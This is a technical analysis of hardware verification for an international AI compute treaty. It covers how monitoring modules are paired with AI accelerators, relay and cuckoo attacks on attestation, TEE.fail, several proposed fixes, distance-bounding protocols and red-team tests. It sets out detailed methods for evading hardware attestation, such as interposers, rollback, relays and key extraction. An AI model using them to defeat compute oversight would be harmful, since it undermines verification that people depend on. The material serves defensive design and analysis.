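Many PCs already contain something close to the pairing a treaty would need. The processor and a separate flash memory chip share a root key, which the flash chip accepts only once. The processor uses the flash chip's counters to check that nobody has replaced its stored data with an older copy. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with an interposer built around a $5 microcontroller.

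AMD's processors sent the flash chip a command to increase its counter but never checked that the counter had increased. An interposer could therefore block the command undetected and later restore the old data. On one laptop, researchers used this to repeatedly erase the record of wrong guesses, which let them find a four-digit Windows PIN in at most 40 hours instead of 69 days. The key exchange and authentication codes worked as intended, so a review of the cryptography alone could have missed the problem.

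Two other weaknesses were less serious. Intel's processors used the same input to generate session keys every time, which made the keys less useful as proof of a fresh session. The counters on chips from all three manufacturers the team tested reset to zero after reaching their maximum, which took four to six weeks of continuous increments. One manufacturer's chips also leaked their session keys. This is more serious, but it involves key theft rather than pairing. None of the companies committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

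The attackers had physical access and plenty of time, as a data centre operator would. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the security of a treaty module than tests that assume a thief who has only a few minutes. Its main limitation is that the processor makers presumably wanted the protection to work, whereas an accelerator maker under pressure from its government might not want that.

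### SPDM, PCI Express and Nvidia's encrypted channel

A module in a PCIe slot could use newer protections for that connection. SPDM authenticates the devices, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates the traffic in hardware, and TDISP controls how a protected virtual machine takes charge of a device. If the traffic passes through a switch or the main processor on its way to the accelerator, it must be encrypted from end to end, because encrypting each hop separately would make the data readable at every device in between.

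de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, built start-up firmware that admits only approved PCIe and USB devices. In an emulated computer, it increased the number of processor cycles during firmware execution by 8 percent on average. This would help an operator keep planted devices out of a server. It gives the verifier little assurance on its own, because the operator could install different firmware.

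Speed shouldn't be an obstacle either. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an AI accelerator whose built-in encryption engines keep up with a PCIe connection carrying 32 gigabytes a second. Availability is more of a problem. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication only with version 6.19 in February 2026. The H100's generation and the newer Blackwell chips still relied on an older method with version 590 of Nvidia's driver, in which encrypted data passes through ordinary shared memory.

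In that method, Nvidia's driver and a security processor on the GPU use SPDM to agree on a master secret. On the H100, they derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds and directions of traffic. Counters prevent an attacker from replaying old messages. This shows that a large commercial accelerator can maintain a secure channel with an external component.

However, the channel connects the GPU to a protected virtual machine on the host, and that virtual machine belongs to whoever is using the GPU. Nvidia designed the channel to protect a cloud customer from the company that runs the servers. Under a treaty, the customer and the data centre may both be on the operator's side, and the channel doesn't connect to the verifier's module. Nvidia would have to change its firmware so that the GPU also opens a channel to the module and reports to it.

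Gu and colleagues also found that when the driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor, the commands are encrypted but most of the surrounding information is not. Someone who controls the host can see which calls are in progress, and may be able to make the system repeat, skip or reorder them. A module that receives readings this way would need protection for the order and number of messages as well as their contents.

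Nvidia's later software lets several H100s work together in a protected mode, but it encrypts only the PCIe traffic. The faster NVLink connections between the GPUs remain unencrypted for performance reasons. Nvidia expected to add NVLink encryption with Blackwell.

### On the data path or beside it

A module on a side connection, such as a management board, remains vulnerable even with encryption. It receives a copy of information that the accelerator doesn't need, so an operator who controls the source can send the module an invented history while the real work continues undisturbed.

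Petrie and Aarne prefer an interlock, a module through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. If an operator feeds false data to an interlock, the accelerator has to compute with the same false data. The module can treat the accelerator as a black box, so it depends less on the maker's firmware. It can also encrypt everything that leaves the protected enclosure, so that an accelerator without its interlock could not decrypt data from the others in its cluster.

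That last protection fails if an operator removes the interlocks from a whole group of accelerators, because the group can then communicate without encryption. The enclosure therefore has to make removal difficult or obvious. The interlock must also cover every route into the accelerator, so a replacement network card is not enough.

An interlock has to be fast. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 would need about 3 percent of its computing power to encrypt all of its NVLink traffic, and about 0.5 percent to encrypt its PCIe traffic. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load. A slower module could authenticate a random sample of the traffic, which would still expose large-scale falsification. The interlock may also need replacing whenever the connections get faster, while a power sensor or management board can stay in use longer.

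A side module is still useful as a second source of readings. If the interlock reports light work while the management board reports full power, the mismatch shows that something is wrong, so the operator has to falsify both reports to hide it. But a scheme that relies only on a side connection needs strong evidence that the accelerator itself produced the readings.

### First pairing, repairs and re-pairing

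Pairing is most vulnerable at the start. If the devices have no certificates they can check, an interposer can agree on one secret with the module and another with the accelerator, then stay between them indefinitely while all later sessions succeed. A write-once key makes this worse because it makes the attacker's key permanent. Certificates prevent the substitution. If there are none, connecting the devices directly in front of witnesses makes it harder.

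The operator may also keep some accelerators out of the pairing ceremony. Petrie and Aarne point out that attackers could divert chips from the supply chain before the chips receive a module, which is easier when the module is a separate part. The number of pairings therefore has to match the number of accelerators in the maker's delivery records.

Repairs regularly give the operator further chances to cheat. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, a site with 10,000 would need 500 new pairings a year, or about ten a week. An operator could falsely report that accelerator 17 has failed, have module 17 paired with a new chip, and move the old chip to a hidden cluster. It could also falsely report that module 17 has broken and keep it, along with its valid key for accelerator 17. The verifier should receive every part that leaves service, or watch its destruction, and cancel the old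 key before approving a new one.

Cancelling a key in the register may not be enough if the devices can return to an earlier state. When Werling, Prein and colleagues restored old flash contents on nine computers, seven detected the change, but two AMD desktops without protected counters accepted the old data. The same attack on a treaty module could restore a cancelled pairing. Each new pairing should therefore increase a counter that cannot be decreased or reset.

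Larger enclosures have the same problem. At the same failure rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one failure within a year, if failures are independent. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working without anyone opening it. This reduces the number of re-pairings, but the spares also need modules, or their computing capacity will be unmonitored.

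Whoever can authorise a re-pairing can undo the whole scheme. If the operator can do it alone and each one takes 30 seconds, a single module could pair with one accelerator after another before each challenge. With hourly one-second challenges in turn, it could serve 116 of them:

`3,600 / (1 + 30) = 116`, rounded down.

Giving the accelerator's maker the power to authorize re-pairing would involve the maker in every repair. Giving that power to the verifier alone would let a rival state keep broken servers out of service, and operators would be right to object. Petrie and Aarne propose that changes to FlexHEG's rules require approval from a set number of named stakeholders. The same arrangement would suit re-pairing, with at least one approval from each side and a record that both can inspect.

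The usual objection to joint approval is that it delays repairs, but the cost seems modest for a site worth $310 million. At ten repairs a week, a weekly visit by both parties would leave about five of 10,000 accelerators waiting at any time, or about $155,000 of idle hardware at mid-2025 prices. Remote approval would be faster, but the verifier could no longer see which devices the operator was connecting. Spare modules should stay sealed and counted between visits, since an operator needs an unpaired module for a false repair.

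### Tests for a reviewer to demand

A reviewer should test complete devices in a working server, with an independent team playing the operator. A description of the protocol would not have revealed that AMD's processors ignored the missing counter updates. The team should at least try the following:

1. Exchange two genuine modules between neighbouring accelerators. Both must fail their next challenge. Then connect two modules to one accelerator and confirm that only the registered one succeeds.
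2. Put an interposer on the connection and drop, repeat, reorder and alter individual messages, including confirmations and error reports. One of the devices must detect each change and the verifier must learn of it.
3. Forward the whole exchange unchanged to an accelerator in another building. Encryption alone will not catch this, so the designer must show which other check does.
4. Reset the module and the accelerator separately during a session. Neither may continue the old session, and the verifier must be able to see that a reset took place.
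5. Restore an earlier copy of each device's stored data after a re-pairing. The cancelled pairing must not work again, even when the counter has reached its maximum.
6. Offer the module an unencrypted connection or an older version of the protocol. It must refuse, including during start-up and firmware updates.
7. Give the team all the secrets from one module. They should be able to impersonate that module and interfere with its accelerator, and nothing else.
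8. Replace the host's firmware, operating system and drivers with the team's own versions, and try to make the module accept false readings. For a current clamp, move the clamp to another accelerator's cable and leave the data connection alone.
9. Attempt a re-pairing with each required approval missing in turn. Afterwards, compare a year of repair records with the parts that the verifier actually received.

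## Checking that all the evidence comes from the same machine

Besides module 17's own report, a verifier may request a report from the server's main processor on which software is running, and one from the accelerator on its identity and firmware. Even if all three reports have valid signatures and the right nonce, the processor could be in one server, the accelerator in another and the module in a third.

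If server A is training a forbidden model on altered firmware, the operator can collect statements from server B, an identical machine with approved firmware, and pass them off as A's. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can forward the same challenge to as many machines as it likes.

A scheme that pairs each module directly with its accelerator often does not need the processor's statement, which removes part of the problem. But many accelerators have no usable secret, and a module on a management board gets its readings through other components. Some schemes will therefore have to combine evidence from several devices.

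### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) described the basic attack on TPMs. A user wants to know whether a computer is safe before typing in a secret. Malicious software on the computer forwards her challenge to a second computer, which the attacker owns. The second computer has a genuine TPM and has started approved software, so its answer is correct. The user then trusts the computer in front of her, and the malicious software reads whatever she types.

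As with module 17, the certificate proves only that the key belongs to a genuine device, not where that device is. Parno wrote the user's assumptions in formal logic and showed that they imply the same computer is both trustworthy and untrustworthy. The faulty assumption was that a TPM must be inside a computer if the computer reports that it is.

Cutting the network connection is not enough to stop the attack, because the attacker physically has the second TPM and can extract its private key. Malicious software given that key can imitate the TPM without outside help. Parno proposed replacing the faulty assumption with a hardware connection that leads directly to the TPM, or with a trusted person who vouches that a particular TPM is in a particular computer. For example, the manufacturer could put a barcode of the TPM's identity on the case for the user to photograph, although on a public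 machine someone could cover or replace it.

Parno also assumed that someone the user trusts, perhaps the user herself, could vouch that nobody had physically tampered with the computer. A verifier checking a rival's data centre has no such person unless an inspector goes there.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

A more recent attack applied the same idea to AI accelerators. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor, which uses encryption to keep the server's other software out. A remote customer therefore checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU.

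In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, named after the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that processors provide for sensitive work. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in a poster on the attack that physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment were enough to extract a key used to authenticate reports from Intel's processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. With the key, the team could sign reports about protected virtual machines that did not exist.

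The team then added a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. Two applications, a language-model interface and a tool for hosting programming notebooks, passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran with no protection. The attack worked without breaking anything in the GPU because the checks did not tie the report to the virtual machine that was supposed to be using the GPU.

Intel responded in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's processors were also vulnerable, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. That position is defensible when a company rents servers from a reputable cloud provider, but under a treaty the suspect has physical access to every server. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated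 that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the weakness will probably last as long as those processors are in use.

Companies have started to check the two reports together. Intel (2026) describes a service that verifies a protected virtual machine and Nvidia's H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. A draft specification at the IETF, the internet standards body, covers cases on Microsoft's Azure cloud where the verifier must also confirm that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound together.

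If the GPU merely signs a message containing the virtual machine's key, the signature doesn't show that the two are connected, because an operator can send the message to any GPU it owns. The GPU should instead sign a record of the secure connection it actually has with the virtual machine. Even that would not have fully stopped TEE.fail, because with a forged processor report, the team could presumably have connected a fake virtual machine to a real GPU of its own.

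### Tying the processor to a TPM

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe a "mix-and-match" attack, in which someone runs a protected virtual machine on their own hardware but forwards all requests for TPM evidence to a server in a respectable cloud. Their defence, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), makes the two kinds of evidence refer to each other. In its stricter version, for customers who rent a whole server, it works like this:

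1. As the server starts, its physical TPM records fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the software that runs virtual machines.
2. A virtual TPM, which is a program on the same server, creates a signing key that works only while those fingerprints match approved values. The physical TPM signs a fingerprint of the new key.
3. The protected virtual machine includes a fingerprint of the same key in its own report, which the processor's attestation system signs.
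4. The verifier checks the nonce, the signatures and the certificates. It also confirms that the key fingerprints match and that the two records of the software agree.

If the operator substitutes a statement from another server's TPM, the key will be wrong and step 4 will fail. The cloud company issues the physical TPM's certificate, which shows that the TPM belongs in one of its data centres.

Two servers with identical software produce identical software records, so the key has to identify the machine. However, the virtual machine receives that key from a program that runs outside the virtual machine's protection. A reviewer should therefore check that the approved software never lets a virtual machine on one server use the virtual TPM of another. Otherwise, the key in step 3 could come from the wrong server, which would be another cuckoo attack. Rezabek and colleagues also warn that copying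 a virtual machine's saved state can copy its TPM key, and they suggest a public register that would reveal duplicate keys.

The whole check took about 0.6 seconds in their tests on Google's cloud. With a physical TPM and the slower of the two servers on which they timed the processor's report, the average times add up to about 1.85 seconds. Either would be fast enough for an hourly check.

The team proved mathematically that the design resists an attacker who controls all the software outside the protected virtual machine, but the proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the cloud company issues its certificates honestly. The team justifies these assumptions by arguing that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would weigh the gains and losses differently,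 and it could order the company to help.

Physical access would also let the operator try to corrupt the record in step 1. Werling, Zahin and Seifert's reset attack shows that this can be cheap on ordinary PCs.

### Certificates from the machine's owner

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses an identifier from the processor instead of the TPM. In each of the main protected processor designs, every chip has a unique identifier, which appears either in the processor's signed report or in the maker's certificate for that chip. The server's owner checks the maker's signature, reads the identifier and issues its own certificate for the chip. Later, the verifier checks the processor's report in the usual way and compares the chip's identifier with the one in the owner's certificate. A report from a machine the owner hasn't certified will fail this comparison.

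This is much faster than using a TPM. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors, and every operation, including issuing and cancelling certificates, took less than 10 milliseconds. Sakurai tested Arm's version on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

TEE Anchor partly protects against TEE.fail. If attackers extract a key from their own server, the maker's certificate links the key to that server's identifier, which is not on the owner's list. But attackers who extract a key from a listed server can forge reports that pass every check. Sakurai excludes this case by making the owner responsible for physical security.

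Under a treaty, the operator can open any listed server. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, diverting 1,000 of them would involve 125 servers. The operator would have to extract a key separately for each server whose reports it wanted to forge, but it could reuse the equipment, so most of the cost would be labour and downtime.

Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out a weakness in *Mind the Gap* that would be especially serious for a treaty. An ownership certificate describes the inventory only at one moment, so a dishonest data centre operator could take a certified machine out of the building, and the machine would go on producing valid proofs until its certificate expired or someone updated the inventory.

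The closest existing model for a treaty may be the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a shared register of chip identifiers and their physical locations. According to Sakurai, registration can involve witnesses from the member organisations and tamper-evident radio tags, and additions require a majority vote. Sakurai presents avoiding these requirements as an advantage of TEE Anchor. It is one for a company vouching for its own servers, but rival states would need the witnesses. They would probably also need both sides to consent to each addition, since a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two parties and could let a larger group of allies outvote a rival.

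### Two programs with the same machine key

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the processor itself to test whether two pieces of evidence come from the same machine. An attestation from Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, can show that a protected program is genuine even though someone has altered the ordinary program that calls it. To address this gap, PRA-TLS adds a measuring service that fingerprints the ordinary program and obtains a statement from the TPM about the server's software.

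An altered program could forward the measurement request to a clean server and return that server's evidence. To detect this, the measuring service has its own protected program. Both protected programs get a key from the processor that depends on the chip and on who signed the program, so programs with the same signer on the same processor get the same key. The measuring service's program encrypts the verifier's nonce with its key. The other program encrypts the same nonce with its own key and compares the results, which will differ if the request went to another server.

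The designers checked a model of the protocol with an automated proof tool and found no successful relay. In a prototype, the median time to set up a connection was 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for an ordinary secure connection. This is about 470 times as long, but still fast enough for a treaty check.

PRA-TLS is attractive for a treaty because the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's word about who owns the server. But the rest of the protocol requires trusting the operator. Sasaki and colleagues assume that the core of the operating system is sound and that no attacker moves the TPM to another machine, but a data centre operator can replace the operating system and move the TPM.

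The comparison may also leave a gap, because the measuring side encrypts only the nonce and sends the TPM's statement separately. A dishonest program might combine the encrypted nonce from its own server with the TPM's statement from a clean server that had received the same nonce. This should fail if the verifier knows which TPM belongs to which server. A treaty version should also compare a fingerprint of all the evidence, so that nobody can replace one part of it.

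Both protected programs run on the main processor, so their shared key doesn't show which accelerator is attached. Covering the accelerator as well would require something like the per-pair keys that link each accelerator to its module.

### What changes if an inspector signs

| Repair | What it ties together | Measured time | Whom or what it trusts | What an operator could do under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
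| DCEA | The processor's report and the server's TPM | About 0.6 s in total | The cloud company, for certificates and physical security | Certify TPMs in secret servers, or tamper with listed ones |
| TEE Anchor | The processor's report and the owner's list | About 5 ms extra | The owner, for the list and physical security | List secret servers, or extract keys from listed ones |
| PRA-TLS | Two protected programs on one processor | About 1.3 s in total | The operating system and whoever guards the TPM | Replace the operating system or move the TPM |

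All three repairs also rely on the makers of the processors and of the TPM, if there is one. None of them covers the accelerator or an external module.

An inspector could close some of these gaps by issuing the certificate instead of the owner. Rezabek and colleagues suggest something similar for servers outside the cloud, with a trusted authority vouching for the hardware and using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. For a treaty, the visit at which both sides pair the modules and accelerators could also produce a certificate for the whole server:

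1. The inspector opens the server, counts the accelerators and traces their connections.
2. The operator resets any device identities that allow it, in case someone extracted their keys before the visit. Sakurai notes that some Intel processors have such a function.
3. The inspector sends a separate nonce to the processor, the TPM, each accelerator and each module, over direct connections where possible, and records the key that signs each answer.
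4. Both sides sign the list of keys and chip identifiers, and seal the server.

This fills the role of the trusted person in Parno's solution. The operator can no longer certify a secret server by itself. It also can't answer for server A with evidence from server B, because B's keys are not on A's list. TEE.fail would become harder too, since the attacker would need a report from an accelerator listed with the processor whose key it had stolen, rather than from any GPU.

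After the inspector signs the certificate and leaves, the operator could try to open the server and extract its keys, or move the whole server to another building. The certificate would remain valid in both cases, so the scheme still needs seals, return visits and some check on location.

An expiry date on certificates limits how long an operator can use a removed server before having to return it or explain its absence. The site with 10,000 accelerators would have 1,250 servers, so inspectors would have to renew about 14 certificates a day if each lasted 90 days. An operator that removed 125 servers just after a visit could complete the 90-day diversion in the earlier example before their certificates expired. With 30-day certificates, it would get only a third of that computation, but inspectors would have to renew about 42 a day. Surprise visits to check a random sample of servers might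 achieve more for the same labour.

The treaty also has to settle who can cancel a certificate. TEE Anchor lets the issuer do this without waiting for the chip's maker, which is useful after a theft. With reporting modules, the verifier could safely have this power alone, because cancelling a certificate only means the verifier stops accepting that server's answers. With enabling modules, a cancellation could shut the server down, which raises the same objection as letting the verifier alone control re-pairing. But requiring the operator's consent would let a cheating operator block the cancellation, so the parties need to agree on a procedure for urgent disputes.

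Finally, anyone who steals the inspector's signing key could certify any server. Requiring the operator's signature on every certificate as well would stop an outsider who has only the inspector's key, but it would not stop the operator, which already has its own key. The inspector therefore still has to guard its key as carefully as if no second signature were required.

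## Measuring whether the module and accelerator are close together

Pairing does not stop a relay. Module 17 could stay in its declared slot and take its readings from an idle chip, while the operator's equipment forwards the module's challenges to accelerator 17, which is training a forbidden model at a secret site.

A relay always adds some delay, because no signal travels faster than light. If an answer arrives quickly enough, the device that produced it must be nearby. Distance-bounding protocols test for this by timing the answers. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first one in 1993, and later work has dealt mainly with contactless bank cards, car keys and door passes.

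The verifier may be thousands of kilometres away, so it can't time the accelerator's answers itself. The module has to time them locally and sign the result. An enabling module can use the same test by withholding its approval until the accelerator passes.

### Slow preparation and fast bits

A normal attestation is hard to time accurately because the device has to compute a signature, and small variations in how long that takes can hide the signal's travel time. Distance-bounding protocols do the slow cryptography before and after the timed exchange, which they keep as simple as possible.

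Hancke and Kuhn designed a version for very cheap devices in 2005, and *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) still presents it as a standard example. Between a module and its accelerator, it would work like this:

1. **Slow preparation.** The two devices exchange nonces. Each combines the nonces with the secret key that the pair shares, and so computes the same two rows of random-looking bits.
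2. **Rapid exchange.** The module starts a timer and sends one random bit. If the bit is 0, the accelerator returns the next bit from the first row. If it is 1, the accelerator returns the next bit from the second row. The module stops the timer, and the two repeat this for *n* rounds.
3. **Final check.** The module compares the answers with its own copy of the rows, and compares each delay with the limit.

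The delay sets an upper limit on the distance *d* between the devices:

`d = v × (t_round trip − t_processing) / 2`

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Signals in a cable travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the module measures a round trip of 60 nanoseconds, and the accelerator takes 20 nanoseconds to respond, the accelerator is at most 4 metres away. An operator could instead send the signal through the air by radio or laser, which is about 50% faster. A careful designer would therefore use the speed of light in the formula, which raises the limit to 6 metres.

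The formula's weak point is the processing time. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) notes that these protocols detect unexpected delay, not relays themselves. An operator who makes the accelerator respond faster than the designer assumed can use the time saved to hide a relay's delay. Halving a 20-nanosecond response leaves time for only one extra metre of cable, but cutting 1 percent from a 100-millisecond calculation leaves time for 100 kilometres. The timed rounds therefore use single bits and almost no computation.

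### The chance of guessing every answer

If the accelerator is too far away to answer in time, the operator can still guess. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the operator's equipment can send the distant accelerator a guessed challenge before the module sends the real one. Half the time the guess is right, and the equipment already has the correct answer. Otherwise it has a bit from the wrong row and has to guess the answer, which works half the time. Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, work through the same calculation for a similar protocol:

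`1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4`

The chance of surviving *n* rounds is therefore (3/4)^*n*.

Brands and Chaum's protocol reduces a relay attacker's chance of passing all *n* rounds to (1/2)^*n*. The accelerator first commits to a row of random bits, which hides them but prevents it from changing them later. In each round, it combines one bit with the module's challenge to produce the answer. At the end, it reveals the bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. Sending the accelerator guessed challenges in advance no longer helps the attacker, because any wrong guess would show up in this record.

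| Rounds | Brands and Chaum, (1/2)^*n* | Hancke and Kuhn, (3/4)^*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 100 |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 64 | 1 in 18 billion billion | 1 in 100 million |

An operator who relies on a relay all day would have to pass 24 hourly checks in a row by guessing, so Hancke and Kuhn's protocol with 32 rounds is stronger than it may look. If more security is needed, 78 rounds would make it slightly stronger than Brands and Chaum's protocol with 32, and the accelerator still would not need to sign anything.

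These figures apply if the module accepts no wrong bits. If it accepts up to two wrong bits out of 32 to allow for a noisy connection, the chance of passing Hancke and Kuhn's protocol by guessing rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 150. For Brands and Chaum's protocol, it rises to about 1 in 8 million.

Some later protocols make each answer depend on all the earlier challenges, which makes guessing harder without requiring a final signature. But Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine (2014), in *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds*, warn that one transmission error can then spoil every later round, and their own version needs a way to detect such errors. A module on a short cable with little noise can use more rounds instead.

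### Mafia, distance and terrorist fraud

Research on distance bounding distinguishes three main kinds of cheating, according to who is dishonest. In an ordinary relay, known as **mafia fraud**, both end devices are honest and the attacker controls only the equipment between them. This describes an operator who can move and rewire the module or accelerator but has not broken into either. Avoine and colleagues trace the name to the cryptographer Adi Shamir's claim that an identification scheme would remain secure even after a million uses in a shop owned by the Mafia. Other researchers pointed out that the shop could relay the exchange.

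In **distance fraud**, the distant device itself is dishonest and has no helper. An operator who controlled accelerator 17's secrets could program it to send its answers before the challenges arrived. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the two rows contain the same bit in about half the positions, so in those rounds the early answer is always right. In the other rounds it is right half the time, so the chance of a right answer in each round is again 3/4.

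**Terrorist fraud** adds an accomplice near the module. The distant device gives the accomplice enough information to pass one test, but does not reveal its own long-term key. In a data centre, the accomplice could be a small box wired to module 17. After the slow preparation, accelerator 17 would send the box both rows of bits, so the box could answer every challenge on time. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol does not prevent this.

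Some protocols discourage terrorist fraud by building the rows so that anyone who has both rows can calculate the long-term key. That might deter a cardholder from helping a thief, but not a data centre operator, who owns both the accelerator and the box. It could help an operator who had found a way to read the rows but not the key. Peris-Lopez and colleagues found that an eavesdropper could learn the key in one such protocol by listening to enough exchanges, if the device's nonces were short enough to repeat. A treaty scheme would do better to use long nonces and keep the rows inside hardware that the operator cannot read or reprogram.

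If the operator has extracted the pair's key, it can put the key into the box. The box is then a clone of the accelerator, at least for this purpose, and will pass any distance test.

### How much cable fits into the timing slack

A signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre of cable, so each metre between module and accelerator adds 10 nanoseconds to the round trip. The extra distance available to a relay is

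`extra cable in metres = timing slack in nanoseconds / 10`

| Timing slack | Extra cable | Where the accelerator could be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nanoseconds | 10 metres | A nearby rack |
| 1 microsecond | 100 metres | Elsewhere in the hall |
| 10 microseconds | 1 kilometre | Another building on the site |
| 1 millisecond | 100 kilometres | Another city |
| 5.5 milliseconds | 550 kilometres | Possibly another country |

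In the last row, the timed step is a TPM signature. If a signature takes 550 milliseconds and honest devices vary by 1 percent, the module has to tolerate 5.5 milliseconds of variation, so the relay can add up to that much delay without being detected.

The table gives the longest possible reach. Forwarding equipment adds delay, which shortens that reach, but an operator can avoid most of the delay by using a longer cable with simple signal boosters instead of a network.

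### A wired defence for bank cards

The closest published model for timing a module and accelerator comes from payment cards. Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, first showed that British chip-and-PIN cards were vulnerable to relay attacks. With the consent of the merchant and cardholder, they put a counterfeit card into a genuine shop terminal. The counterfeit card sent the terminal's messages over a wireless link to a fake terminal holding the real card, and the payment went through. In tests with a handheld reader for online banking, the relay still worked with three seconds of added delay, which is long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back.

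A shorter time limit would not have stopped the attackers, who could have requested predictable data from the card in advance or run its clock slightly fast. The card's encryption could take around 100 milliseconds, so speeding it up by 1 percent would save about a millisecond, in which light travels 300 kilometres.

Drimer and Murdoch therefore adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to a wired connection and built it on a programmable chip. The terminal side used a 200 MHz clock, which gave a resolution of 1.5 metres. It sent 64 one-bit challenges and rejected the card if any answer was wrong, which was practical because errors were extremely rare. The card also contributed a nonce. Without it, an attacker could have run the exchange twice with the same values, sending only zeros and then only ones, and collected both rows of answers.

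They tested the circuit over lines of 0.3, 1 and 2 metres. On the shortest line, a reading caught the correct answer 20 nanoseconds after the clock signal, but 15 nanoseconds was too early. They estimated that an attacker with perfect equipment would have to be within about 6 metres, even using every trick they could think of, such as cooling the card to speed up its circuits and reading each challenge before the signal had fully settled.

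The most encouraging result for a treaty is that this took very little hardware. The circuits for both sides used less than 0.5 percent of the programmable chip, and the responding side needed little more than two rows of memory and simple control logic. An accelerator maker could add such a circuit using very little chip area, but this would require a new chip design and the maker's cooperation.

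The experiment ran both ends of the exchange on the same chip, with cables looping out and back, so it didn't show how a separate accelerator would behave in a hot, electrically noisy server. The defence also assumes that nobody has tampered with the terminal, because everyone else has to rely on the delay it reports. In a treaty scheme, the module would do the terminal's job. A sealed module that both sides have inspected is easier to trust than a card terminal in a shop, but if the operator broke into it, its timing results would be useless.

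### Why TPMs are difficult to time

Parno considered distance bounding as a defence against the cuckoo attack but rejected it for the TPMs of 2008 because they took half a second or more to produce a signature. The time also varied considerably, both within one device and between brands. Light could travel around the Earth about four times while an average TPM signed.

In *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), Fink, Sherman and colleagues tried to get around this by timing many signatures together. They considered a public kiosk, such as a cash machine, that criminals had replaced with an impostor. The impostor would forward challenges to the real kiosk. A user's smart card would request 200 signed reports in a row and compare the total time with earlier measurements from a kiosk known to be genuine.

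On a Dell desktop, each run of 200 reports took about 149 seconds, or almost three-quarters of a second per report. The runs in the main group were so consistent that an extra 0.82 milliseconds over a whole run would have been noticeable. Fink and colleagues calculated that a relay would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits a second to add less delay than that. Wireless technology of the time was too slow, so criminals would have needed a visible cable.

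A cable would not stand out in a data centre, and an H100's route to the wider network carries roughly 70 times as much data. Distance would then be the main constraint. The 0.82 milliseconds spread over 200 exchanges is about 4 microseconds each, or 400 metres of cable. That is a big improvement on 550 kilometres and would be useful if a real system could achieve it.

It probably couldn't. The 0.82 milliseconds came only from the largest group of similar timings. Of the 398 runs in Fink and colleagues' table, 46 took 4 or 8 milliseconds longer, probably because the operating system had interrupted the test program. All 46 would have failed the check even with no relay present. Fink and colleagues had also switched off many background services, measured the TPM and the smart card separately, and never tested the complete system. They acknowledged that false alarms were likely.

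Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues (2022), in *SYNERGÍA*, consider the approach impractical for data centres for these reasons. They instead time the server's main processor, which is faster than the TPM. A protected program on the processor measures its distance from "trusted beacons", which are computers that nobody can move out of the data centre, to establish that the processor is in the building. During a controlled start-up, the program also shares a random secret with the TPM, so that it can later recognise the same TPM and tie it to the processor.

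A treaty scheme could divide the work in the same way. If the module's signing chip is slow, the designer could time a small, fast circuit in the same sealed package and use keys to link the two. The beacons would be harder to arrange. Ozga and colleagues assume that an organisation controls its own building and keeps attackers away from the hardware, but under a treaty the inspectors would have to install and seal the beacons themselves.

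### ProximiTEE, a plug-in device that checks a processor

Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018), in *ProximiTEE*, designed something close to an external verification module. It is a small device that plugs into a server's USB port and checks that a protected program, or enclave, is running on that server and not on one elsewhere. Puddu (2023), in *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*, gives the full design and measurements:

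1. The remote verifier opens a secure connection to the device, whose public key it already has.
2. The device checks the enclave's attestation and opens a secure connection to the enclave.
3. The device sends the enclave an encrypted random number. The enclave adds one and sends it back, also encrypted. They do this 50 times.
4. If at least 30 percent of the answers arrive within 186 microseconds, the device tells the verifier that the enclave is nearby.

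This is much faster than timing a TPM because the enclave signs nothing during the timed part. The pass mark is low because ordinary computers often answer late even when nobody is relaying messages. A low pass mark is safe only because nobody can guess a whole encrypted message. The same rule would make a protocol with one-bit answers very weak. If it required only ten on-time answers in 32 rounds, a relay could guess those ten and forward the rest correctly but late. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, this would work about once in 18 attempts.

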